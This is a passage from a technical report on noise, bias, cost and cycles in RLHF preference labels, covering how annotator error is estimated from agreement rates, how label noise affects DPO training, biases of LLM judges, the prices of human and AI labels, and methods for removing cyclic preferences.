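At 73% agreement, 2a − 1 is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and ε is 0.16, so about 16% of the labels are wrong. This error rate is lower than the 27% of pairs on which the annotators disagree, because only one of the two labels is wrong in each disagreement.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose annotators always get 46% of the pairs right and toss a coin on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, because half of the coin tosses match, but now 27% of the labels are wrong. If annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, the average error rate can be anywhere from the formula's estimate (here 16%) to the disagreement rate (here 27%).

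The table below applies both limits to published figures. The first row comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The InstructGPT rows come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The Anthropic row comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the company's widely used helpful-harmless dataset. The last three rows come from *Safe RLHF* (2023).

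| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| InstructGPT, training data | Annotators with each other | 72.6% | 16% | 27% |
| InstructGPT, separate evaluation team | Annotators with each other | 77.3% | 13% | 23% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | 25% | 37% |
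| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | Crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% | 26% | 38% |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers with each other | 69.00% | 19% | 31% |
| Safe RLHF, safety only | Crowdworkers with each other | 66.53% | 21% | 33% |

OpenAI's evaluation team agreed with one another more often than the annotators who made the training data, even though only the training annotators had passed a screening test. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. Its 63% figure comes from about 320 pairs, which the researchers suspect were a poor sample. In the Safe RLHF rows, crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, which suggests that some of the disagreement over a single label came from people weighing the two differently.

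A later benchmark, *HREF* (2024), falls in the same range. It collected four labels per pair and measured how well each annotator matched the others. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because annotators first had to get at least nine out of ten easy pairs right.

*Learning to summarize* also allows a rough check on how errors are distributed across pairs. On a subset of the data, single annotators matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority label of three annotators matched them 77% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority should match the researchers about 78% of the time. If all the errors came from random guesses on pairs that annotators could not judge, the figure would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to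 the first case, although these agreement rates have margins of error of several points.

### When the conversion fails

The formula also assumes that both annotators are equally reliable. If their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, then 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). At Anthropic's 63% agreement rate, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% if the researchers were always right, 34% if the researchers were wrong 10% of the time, and 25% if both groups were equally unreliable.

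Shared mistakes cause more trouble because they raise agreement. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken links. Two annotators who both skip fact-checking can agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement raises the formula's estimate of their accuracy. Running the same LLM judge twice is an extreme case because both runs share every systematic fault.

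Filtering can also raise agreement without improving annotators' judgment. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) reports agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness scores was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, added reviews, removed untrusted annotators and kept only the three most similar ratings out of up to five. It rose again to 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10% of samples with the widest remaining disagreement. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations.

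Some of that gain reflects better annotation, but some is automatic. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three of them will always match, so keeping the three most similar labels produces perfect agreement from pure noise. A longer rating scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses similar filters and reports a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. That figure describes only the labels kept after filtering, so it can't be converted to a noise rate for all the labels collected.

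### Error and honest disagreement

People can disagree because their preferences differ, but the formula assumes that every disagreement involves a mistake. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to a certain question and 40% prefer long ones. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, and the formula will give an error rate of 40%, even though nobody has made a mistake.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) measured how often annotators disagreed in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and in the unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the annotations were ties or slight preferences. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Restoring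 the discarded annotations also gave HelpSteer2 a much lower kappa for preferences between answers, 0.389.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded what seemed to divide the annotators. A pair could have several causes, and these are the most common ones:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
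| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. The study had no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button or skimmed, and a careless label on two answers of different lengths could easily end up under "length". The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The study shows that many disagreements have a reasonable explanation, but it cannot establish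 how many of the labels were mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) puts pure annotation error at under 25% in the same two datasets, so that figure has the same limits.

The *Selbstzweck* paper argues that better annotator training, clearer guidelines and a better interface can reduce errors, but cannot remove genuine differences and should not be used to try. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. It filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors, and counts as disagreement only variation that leaves the order of the two answers intact. This definition excludes cases where two people sincerely prefer opposite answers, which Zhang and colleagues studied.

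An annotator may also have no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies a long-standing finding from survey research that people asked for an opinion they don't have will often give one anyway. A label produced this way is neither a mistake about the annotator's preference nor a sincere minority view.

As with cycles, repeat labels from the same person help tell these cases apart. Ideally, they are collected some weeks later with the answers in the opposite order. In the 60 to 40 example, each person would agree with their earlier choice nearly every time, while different people would agree only 52% of the time. If people disagree with themselves as often as with each other, the disagreement comes mostly from slips or opinions made up on the spot.

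When annotators split evenly between two answers, a reward model could represent this by giving both the same score. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer clearly higher on diverging pairs, much as they did when annotators agreed. This happened even when the models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. Using the gap between scores to detect diverging pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did modestly better, with a detection AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that how developers pool conflicting labels determines which readings of a prompt a model can learn.

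### How much noise costs in training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of noise directly. They first collected noise rates from earlier work:

| Source of the labels | Dataset | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| Language models | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Language models | Reddit summaries | 22% |
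| Language models | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| Language models | Anthropic helpful-harmless | about 28–30% |
| Language models | Meta helpfulness and safety | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21.3–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3% |
| Reward models | WebGPT | 34.8% |
| Reward models | Meta helpfulness and safety | 35.5–36.8% |

These rates measure disagreement with reference labels, which contain errors of their own. The true error rates could therefore be lower, just as 27% disagreement can mean 16% error.

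For their experiment, Gao and colleagues used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each task they trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T5-XXL, on the human preference pairs and treated its scores as the truth. They then fine-tuned a much smaller model, T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, and had it write eight answers to each prompt. They grouped the answers into four pairs and labelled each pair from the gold scores, with one of three kinds of noise:

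- **Random:** each correct label flips with a fixed probability.
- **Stochastic:** the label follows a Bradley-Terry probability, σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores and a larger γ makes the labels noisier. For 25% noise on the summaries, γ was 1.25. A pair with a gap of 1 then gets the wrong label 31% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 4 only 4% of the time.
- **Gaussian:** each answer's gold score receives a random error, and the higher corrupted score wins. This imitates an imperfect reward model.

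Finally, they trained T5-Large with DPO at noise rates up to 50% and measured its win rate. This is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The three kinds of noise were similarly harmful at equal noise rates. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time, but with completely random labels it did worse than the starting model.

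Simple arithmetic helps explain the curve's shape. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, 1 − ε of them push the model the right way and ε push it the wrong way, leaving a net push of 1 − 2ε. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% cuts the net push by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 35% to 45% cuts it by two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1. On the error rates estimated above, the InstructGPT labels would lie on the gentle part of the curve, while the upper estimates for the Anthropic and Safe RLHF data come close to the steep part. A developer whose labels are near the steep part has much more to gain from making them cleaner.

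### What stronger regularization and filtering did

Gao and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on the same setup. The first was to regularize the model more strongly, either by raising β, which keeps it closer to the reference model, or by raising dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A higher β generally didn't help and sometimes hurt performance, and more dropout hurt it significantly.

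The other remedy was to discard doubtful pairs. They used the gold scores to calculate the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins, and kept a pair only if this probability exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 requires a score gap of at least 1.39. This threshold removed more than half the data, which they did not replace, but it still consistently improved the results for stochastic and Gaussian noise, on both tasks and at every noise rate. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that performance fell.

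Filtering did not help with random flips. It discarded pairs with narrow gaps without checking whether the label agreed with the gap, and random flips are as common in wide-gap pairs as in narrow-gap ones. Stochastic and Gaussian errors are more common in narrow-gap pairs, so discarding those pairs removes many of these errors.

The filter took its confidence from the same gold scores that defined the correct labels, which no developer has. With real data, confidence has to come from an imperfect reward model or several annotators' votes, so the gain may be smaller. The trained model was also very small by current standards.

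### Larger models

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, tested Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's sets of statements that test whether a model has a particular trait, such as a desire to remove safety precautions, because the helpful-harmless dataset already contained an estimated 25–30% noise. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained the models with DPO and two related losses.

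Models tolerated more label noise when their internal representations of the two kinds of example were farther apart. Im and Li measured the distance between the average representation of each kind. For Llama 3.1 8B, this distance was 5.1 for removing safety precautions and 18.3 for willingness to make acausal trades, and accuracy held up to a higher noise rate on the second trait. The instruction-tuned 8B model had larger distances and was the most robust to noise, while the 3B model had the smallest distances and was the least robust. A developer can calculate this distance before training, but has to recalculate it for each new model.

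Their theory also implies that when the two kinds of example are poorly separated, the number of labels needed to maintain accuracy grows with the noise rate ε at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors. By that measure, 20% noise requires about 2.8 times as many labels as clean data, 30% requires about 6 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many. More labels can therefore compensate for moderate random noise, but at 40% it would usually be cheaper to improve the labels.

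Im and Li measured how often the trained model ranked a held-out pair correctly, not how well it wrote. Their results support the general shape of the earlier curve for modern models, but don't show how many points a given noise rate would take off the win rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports win rates for Llama 3.2 3B with up to 40% of labels randomly flipped, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also reports win rates, but both do so mainly to compare noise-robust losses.

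### Systematic bias in AI-generated labels

In all three noise types that Gao and colleagues tested, the better answer in any pair was still more likely than not to be labelled as preferred. A biased judge can break that condition. Suppose the longer answer is better in two thirds of the pairs, and a judge labels all of these correctly but gets 60% of the remaining third wrong because it favours longer answers. Its overall noise rate is only 20%, the same as if one label in five were flipped at random. But where the shorter answer is better, its labels favour the longer one by 60 to 40, and more labels from this judge would only make the model more confident in that error.

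*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested something similar by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's data with some labels flipped to favour shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a loss designed to withstand noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. A method that assumes random errors can therefore make results worse when the errors are systematic.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that the order, length and sentiment of answers influence LLM judges, and that the judges favour their own outputs. A model trained on their labels can pick up these biases. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a simple rule that preferred the larger model's answer. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's preference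 for longer answers is the likely cause, but doesn't isolate it.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether errors are systematic. In *HREF*, the best setup with GPT-4 Turbo as judge matched human annotators 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% for people. The judge's errors could still be concentrated on one kind of answer while the human errors were scattered. Human labels can also be less accurate than labels produced with a model's help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human annotators working without a language model matched gold labels less often than a process in which people guided and checked a model's labels. This was particularly true on objective tasks, where models with tools are good at verifying facts.

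A more useful check is to have careful annotators relabel a random sample of the judge's pairs and break down the disagreements by features such as whether the judge chose the longer answer or the one shown first. With 200 pairs in a group, the margin of error on the judge's disagreement rate is about 7 percentage points. Position bias is simpler to test if the answers are shown in random order, because without bias the average preference for the second answer over the first should be close to zero. HelpSteer3's human annotators averaged −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

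Adding a few human labels to a large set of biased AI labels barely reduces the bias. If a judge chooses the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs where people would choose it in 50%, adding 1,000 human labels lowers the combined share only to 59.9%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to measure the bias. The judge also labels the pairs that people labelled, and the method calculates the DPO loss on those pairs with each set of labels. The average difference estimates the judge's bias, and the method subtracts it from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method reweights those pairs to resemble the AI-labelled ones.

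Xia and colleagues report that this method did better than simply mixing the two sources on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and nearly as well as training on human labels alone. The method treats the human labels as unbiased, so any mistake the labellers have in common stays in the trained model.

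## Costing paired and unpaired labels

Collecting more labels to outweigh noise, or a clean human sample to correct a biased judge, costs money, and the amount depends largely on how much each annotator has to read.

### What goes into the price

A pairwise label requires two answers, which cost almost nothing to generate. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate about 105,000 conversations, each ending in two alternative answers, at a reported cost of $15.56. A larger model would cost more, but still little compared with an annotator's time.

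The annotator then reads the conversation so far and both answers. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report an average of 2,638 characters of context and 1,695 characters per answer. Comparing two answers means reading about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words. Marking one answer as desirable or undesirable means reading about 4,300 characters, which is 72% as much. In the HelpSteer2 preference data, where contexts are shorter, the figure is 60%. It drops to 50% when there is no context and approaches 100% when annotators judge short summaries of a long document. Based on reading time alone, a single label should cost between 50% and 100% as much as a comparison.

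Quality control adds to the cost of both paired and unpaired labels. For HelpSteer3, three to five people compared each pair, and each person wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The original HelpSteer2 labels were ratings of single answers, and Wang and colleagues had their contractor put each one through at least two human reviews.

A user who clicks a thumbs-up button has already asked the question and read the answer for their own reasons, so the developer pays no wages for the label, only the cost of building the button and of storing and filtering the results. These clicks have their own biases, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure for the cost of a usable click.

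### Published prices

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made an early estimate of the cost of human and AI labels. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and a Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, so a human comparison cost $0.67. Each GPT-4 judgment used an 830-token prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning. The model judged each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of $0.06. The estimate leaves out annotator training, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the LLM judge.

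Later cost estimates vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates the cost directly from its own annotation project, where a comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Banerjee and colleagues had no such figure, so they took the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid crowdworkers for red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful answers) and divided it by the number of conversations. Two other studies priced simpler labels, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) for hate speech in TikTok comments and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) for opinions about particular features of a product or service.

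| Source | What the annotator did | Human price per label | AI price per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Compared two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Compared two answers | $0.10–$0.70 | $0.01–$0.05 (assumed) |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Compared two answers | $1.30 (estimated) | $0.01 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Labelled opinions in one text | about $0.18 | $0.0025–$0.36 |
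| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Labelled one short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |

The last two rows show that judging one short text can be cheap. The hate-speech annotators earned £9 an hour and spent about 19 seconds on each comment, and the platform's fee made up a quarter of the bill. These prices don't apply to long answers, because an annotator can't read a HelpSteer3 conversation in 19 seconds.

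Citing earlier papers, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, put a comparison at 5 to 10 minutes of expert work and $10 to $30. That is far more than any figure in the table, but it isn't absurd for long answers with several annotators. At Google's 2023 rate, paying one person to read a HelpSteer3 pair would cost about $2.20, and three to five people would cost $6.60 to $11, not counting the time to write justifications. Pay also depends on who does the work. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the contractor Scale AI sets it by project, required skills and local living costs.

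No published study appears to have measured the cost of both comparisons and single labels for the same answers. Claims that one is cheaper are based on arithmetic like the reading estimate above, or on a comparison between different tasks.

### How comparisons multiply

The gap widens when each prompt has more than two answers. For n answers, comparing every pair takes n(n−1)/2 labels, while marking each answer separately takes n. *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in that series, gives this as a reason for collecting ratings instead of comparisons.

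| Answers per prompt | Comparisons to cover every pair | Single labels | Most pairs that single labels can put in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 25 |

With two answers, comparing every pair takes one label and labeling each answer separately takes two. The counts are equal at three answers, and from four onward single labels require fewer. The last column shows the information lost by using single labels. They sort the answers into desirable and undesirable groups but give no order within a group. Even when the groups are the same size, eight single labels leave 12 of the 28 pairs undecided.

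Developers also rarely need every comparison. If preferences are transitive, a standard sorting method ranks eight answers in at most 17 comparisons, and a knockout tournament finds the best one in seven. But sorting skips the comparisons that could reveal a cycle.

### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a comparison costs $0.50, the figure *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses in its budgeting example, and a single label costs two thirds of that, in the middle of the range from the reading estimate for the HelpSteer data. The cost of generating the answers is small enough to ignore.

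| What the developer collects | How many for $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Pairs, one label each | 20,000 |
| Pairs, three labels each | 6,666 |
| Prompts with four answers, all six pairs compared once | 3,333 |
| Single answers, one label each | 30,000 |
| Single answers, three labels each | 10,000 |

The same budget therefore buys 1.5 times as many single labels as comparisons, a modest saving. Naively splitting the 20,000 pairs, as described earlier, would give 40,000 unpaired records, more than the 30,000 collected directly, but the split labels record only which answer won.

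Labelling each pair three times looks like poor value if the aim is only to train a model. If each label is wrong 25% of the time, independently, the majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time. Im and Li's result suggests a rough rule that a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one. By this rule, the 20,000 pairs with one label are worth about 5,000 clean pairs, while the 6,666 with three labels are worth about 3,150. This comparison assumes that errors are random and that new pairs are as useful as the old ones. Repeat labels are still the only direct way to measure how often annotators disagree, but a developer needs them on only a sample of the data. The same applies to unpaired labels.

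Only paired data needs to be checked for cycles, because single labels can't form them. Suppose a developer runs the test described earlier on 1,000 prompts with one pair each. The two missing comparisons per prompt cost $1,000. If 150 of the triples come out cyclic, collecting five new labels per pair for them and for a comparison group of the same size takes another 4,500 comparisons and costs $2,250. The total is $3,250, almost a third of the budget.

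### Whether comparisons are easier to make

The price difference matters less if comparisons produce better labels. Many researchers believe they do, an idea usually traced to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. An annotator may not know whether an essay deserves three or four out of five, but can still see that it is better than another essay.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared the two kinds of label on machine translation, using 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations separately on a five-point scale, and another 14 compared the 400 pairs, with the option of no preference. Some items appeared twice so that the study could measure each rater's consistency as well as agreement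 between raters. It measured both with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Measure | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.2308 | 0.2385 |
| Agreement between people, ratings standardized for each rater | 0.2820 | not applicable |
| Agreement of people with themselves | 0.4014 | 0.5085 |
| Perceived ease, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.69 |

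People found comparisons slightly easier and were more consistent with themselves when making them, but the difference in consistency was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Agreement between people was low and almost identical for the two tasks. Agreement on the ratings improved after the researchers adjusted for each person's habit of scoring high or low. Dropping the least self-consistent people raised agreement further, to 0.51 for eight raters and 0.39 for five comparers.

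Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. The correlation with a standard measure of translation errors was −0.22 for the ratings model and −0.13 for the comparisons model (more negative is better). Using these models to improve a translation system raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and 27.8 with comparisons.

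These results are evidence against comparisons being clearly more reliable, but they don't show that thumbs-up labels are better. A five-point rating carries more information than a binary one. The ratings did best after standardization, which needs many labels from the same person and so isn't possible for a user who clicks once. Each rater also made 1,000 judgments, counting repeats, while each comparer made 500, so the reward model for ratings had twice as many judgments per person. Translation also has a fairly clear standard of correctness. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings that shoppers gave to translated product titles had failed, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

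The choice between paired and unpaired labels also depends on the question. To evaluate their models for harmlessness, Lee and colleagues asked people to mark each answer as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. Comparisons are a poor fit when both answers pass or both fail, but they work better than single labels when the developer wants the better of two good answers.

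### Which comparisons are worth buying

Sun and colleagues trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs, varying the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38% and the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. The labels came from a gold reward model, which made more mistakes on pairs with similar scores. To test each reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt and recorded the gold model's score for its choice.

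Sun and colleagues trained some reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and others as ordinary classifiers. For the classifiers, they split each pair, labelled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and used the classifier's output as the score. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better as errors increased. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of labels instead, the classifiers did better at every dataset size.

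By the estimates above, more than 10% of the labels are wrong in most human preference data, so this is encouraging for training on single labels. But we can learn little from it about collecting them, because every label in the experiment came from a comparison and none came from a person.

Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues also had the gold model compare answers to different prompts, and these labels produced better reward models. They probably helped partly because same-prompt comparisons never show how answers to one prompt rank against answers to another. The gain was largest when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and randomly drawn answers were about as close in score as pairs chosen for their similarity.

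People may struggle to compare answers to different prompts. The gold model scores every answer on one scale, but an annotator would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem. The annotator would also have to read two contexts instead of one. At HelpSteer3's average lengths, that raises the reading per comparison from about 6,000 characters to 8,700, or 44%, so the $10,000 budget would buy about 13,900 comparisons instead of 20,000. Whether the better reward model is worth having fewer comparisons depends on how accurately people can make them, which the experiment didn't test.

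### When a language model does the labelling

The cost argument for unpaired feedback has so far assumed that people make the labels, and cheap AI labels weaken it. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of about one cent per pair, $10,000 buys around 980,000 comparisons. Most of that cent goes to repeated votes, since their judge voted 32 times on each pair. At the mid-2026 rates they used, the tokens in Lee and colleagues' two GPT-4 calls would cost about $0.0006, roughly a hundredth of the 2023 price. An unpaired label would cost even less, but few developers would change their data format to save a fraction of a cent.

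AI labels can be expensive too. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro costs $0.36 per example, assuming about 10,000 tokens each, double what one crowdworker's label cost. Repeated sampling doesn't always improve the labels. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples of a model's reasoning, its labels agreed with people's 73% to 76% of the time, compared with 78% for a single deterministic pass.

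Lee and colleagues found that models trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. For summaries, people preferred the AI-label model to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, and the human-label model 73% of the time. Neither was preferred in a direct comparison. Banerjee and colleagues compared what the same money buys. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 tier for human data. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data hardly helped at budgets up to $1,000, which bought 76 to 769 pairs. At $13,000, it overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not overtake it on summaries for any of them.

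The comparison depends heavily on the $1.30 price. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and the conclusions held. But at the $0.10 to $0.70 in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 10,000 pairs in the top tier would cost $1,000 to $7,000, and the low end of that range matches the largest synthetic budget. The price could just as easily be higher with three to five annotators per pair, as in HelpSteer3. The comparison also relies on a language model to judge the results, and that model may favour the same kinds of responses as the model that labelled the synthetic data.

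The LLM judge's lower accuracy also narrows the price gap. On subjective questions, an LLM judge agreed with *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s verified labels 63% of the time, and people without LLM tools agreed 76% of the time. If all the disagreements were random errors, then by the (1 − 2ε)² rule, as much information as one clean label provides would cost about $0.15 from a one-cent judge and $1.85 from a 50-cent annotator. The judge's price advantage would fall from 50 times to about 12. That figure doesn't hold if the judge's errors are systematic.

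Many developers therefore combine human and AI labels. Lambert describes sending difficult items to people and the rest to a model, and recommends trying AI feedback first. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label everything, trains a reward model on those labels, and uses its scores to find the items the language model probably got wrong. People then relabel only those items. If a model labels 100,000 pairs at $0.01 each and people relabel the most doubtful 10% at $0.50 each, the total is $6,000, compared with $50,000 for human labels alone. Because the reward model is trained on the labels it checks, it may miss mistakes the language model makes consistently, so some of the human budget should go to randomly chosen pairs.

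*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives an example budget of $50,000 for 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 human-guided AI labels at $0.05 each. These use the whole budget, so the several million further AI labels in the example, at $0.01 each, would add tens of thousands of dollars. The project's annotators, fewer than 20 people, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 50,000 human labels would take them four to six months.

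## Keeping paired data and correcting for noise and cycles

A developer who already has paired data can try to correct it before paying for a different kind of label. The least disruptive option is to clean the labels and leave training unchanged. Another is to change the loss, which takes a few lines of code but requires an estimate of the noise rate. Replacing the single score per answer takes the most work, since it requires a new reward model and usually a new training algorithm. It makes sense only if the cycles are real.

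### Removing cycles from the labels

Low-confidence pairs can be discarded one at a time, as in the filtering experiments described earlier, but removing cycles requires looking at all the answers to a prompt together. Suppose a judge compares four answers in all six pairs and prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D, C to D, and D to A. Every label except the last fits the ranking A, B, C, D. Two methods published in 2025 clean up such a group in different ways.

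*ELSPR* shows the judge each pair in both orders and treats the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. It draws the comparison graph, with arrows in both directions for a tie, and finds groups of answers in which a path of arrows leads from any answer to any other. Every cycle lies inside such a group. Within each group, the method counts each answer's wins and replaces the arrows with new ones from answers with more wins to answers with fewer, treating equal counts as ties. It then keeps only the original labels that agree with the new graph.

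In the example, all four answers belong to one group. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so the new graph places A and B above C and D. The labels that survive are A over C, B over C, and B over D. The method also drops A over B and C over D, although dropping D over A alone would have removed every cycle.

*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the smallest set of labels needed to break every cycle. This set is called a minimum feedback arc set, and here it contains only D over A. Each answer's score is then its wins minus its losses among the remaining labels, which gives A 2, B 1, C −1 and D −2. Exhaustive search is practical for up to about ten answers. Larger groups need an approximation because solving the problem exactly quickly becomes too slow.

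Removing the fewest labels works well when one label is out of line, but less well on a three-way cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Removing any one of the three labels breaks the cycle, so the choice is arbitrary. If the method removes C over A, wins minus losses becomes 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, a clear ranking that the labels don't support. With all three labels kept, every answer would score zero. *ELSPR* would drop all three labels, which loses data but avoids imposing an order.

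### What cleaning achieved

*ELSPR* cleans the training data for an LLM judge rather than a chat model. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compared answers from 14 language models to the AlpacaEval questions. The researchers then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either all the raw labels or the roughly 80% left after cleaning. They tested the resulting judges on answers from seven other models.

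The share of answers that fell inside a cyclic group dropped from 64.28% with raw labels to 50.50% with cleaned ones. Removing a random 20% of the labels made little difference, so the drop depended on which labels the method removed. Both percentages are far higher than the strict-cycle rates reported earlier, most of which were below 5%, but they measure something broader. Ties count as arrows in both directions, so a few order-dependent verdicts can pull many answers into one group.

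Cleaning the labels made the small judge more consistent but barely changed how often it agreed with people. Agreement averaged 66.5% with raw labels and 67.1% with cleaned ones, a difference of roughly four questions on a test set of about 650.

Liu and colleagues clean labels during reinforcement learning. At each step the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge (usually Qwen3-32B) compares every pair, and the scores computed after cleaning serve as rewards. They first tested judges on a benchmark with four answers per prompt. The judges produced at least one cycle on an average of 4.9% of prompts, and the worst judge did so on 6.7%. Random labels would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of six labels are consistent with a ranking.

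They also tried four wordings of the judge's instructions. The wording with the fewest cycles (2.3% of prompts) was the least accurate (76.8%), and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) was the most accurate (85.7%). Four wordings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier point that a judge with a fixed bias can be perfectly consistent.

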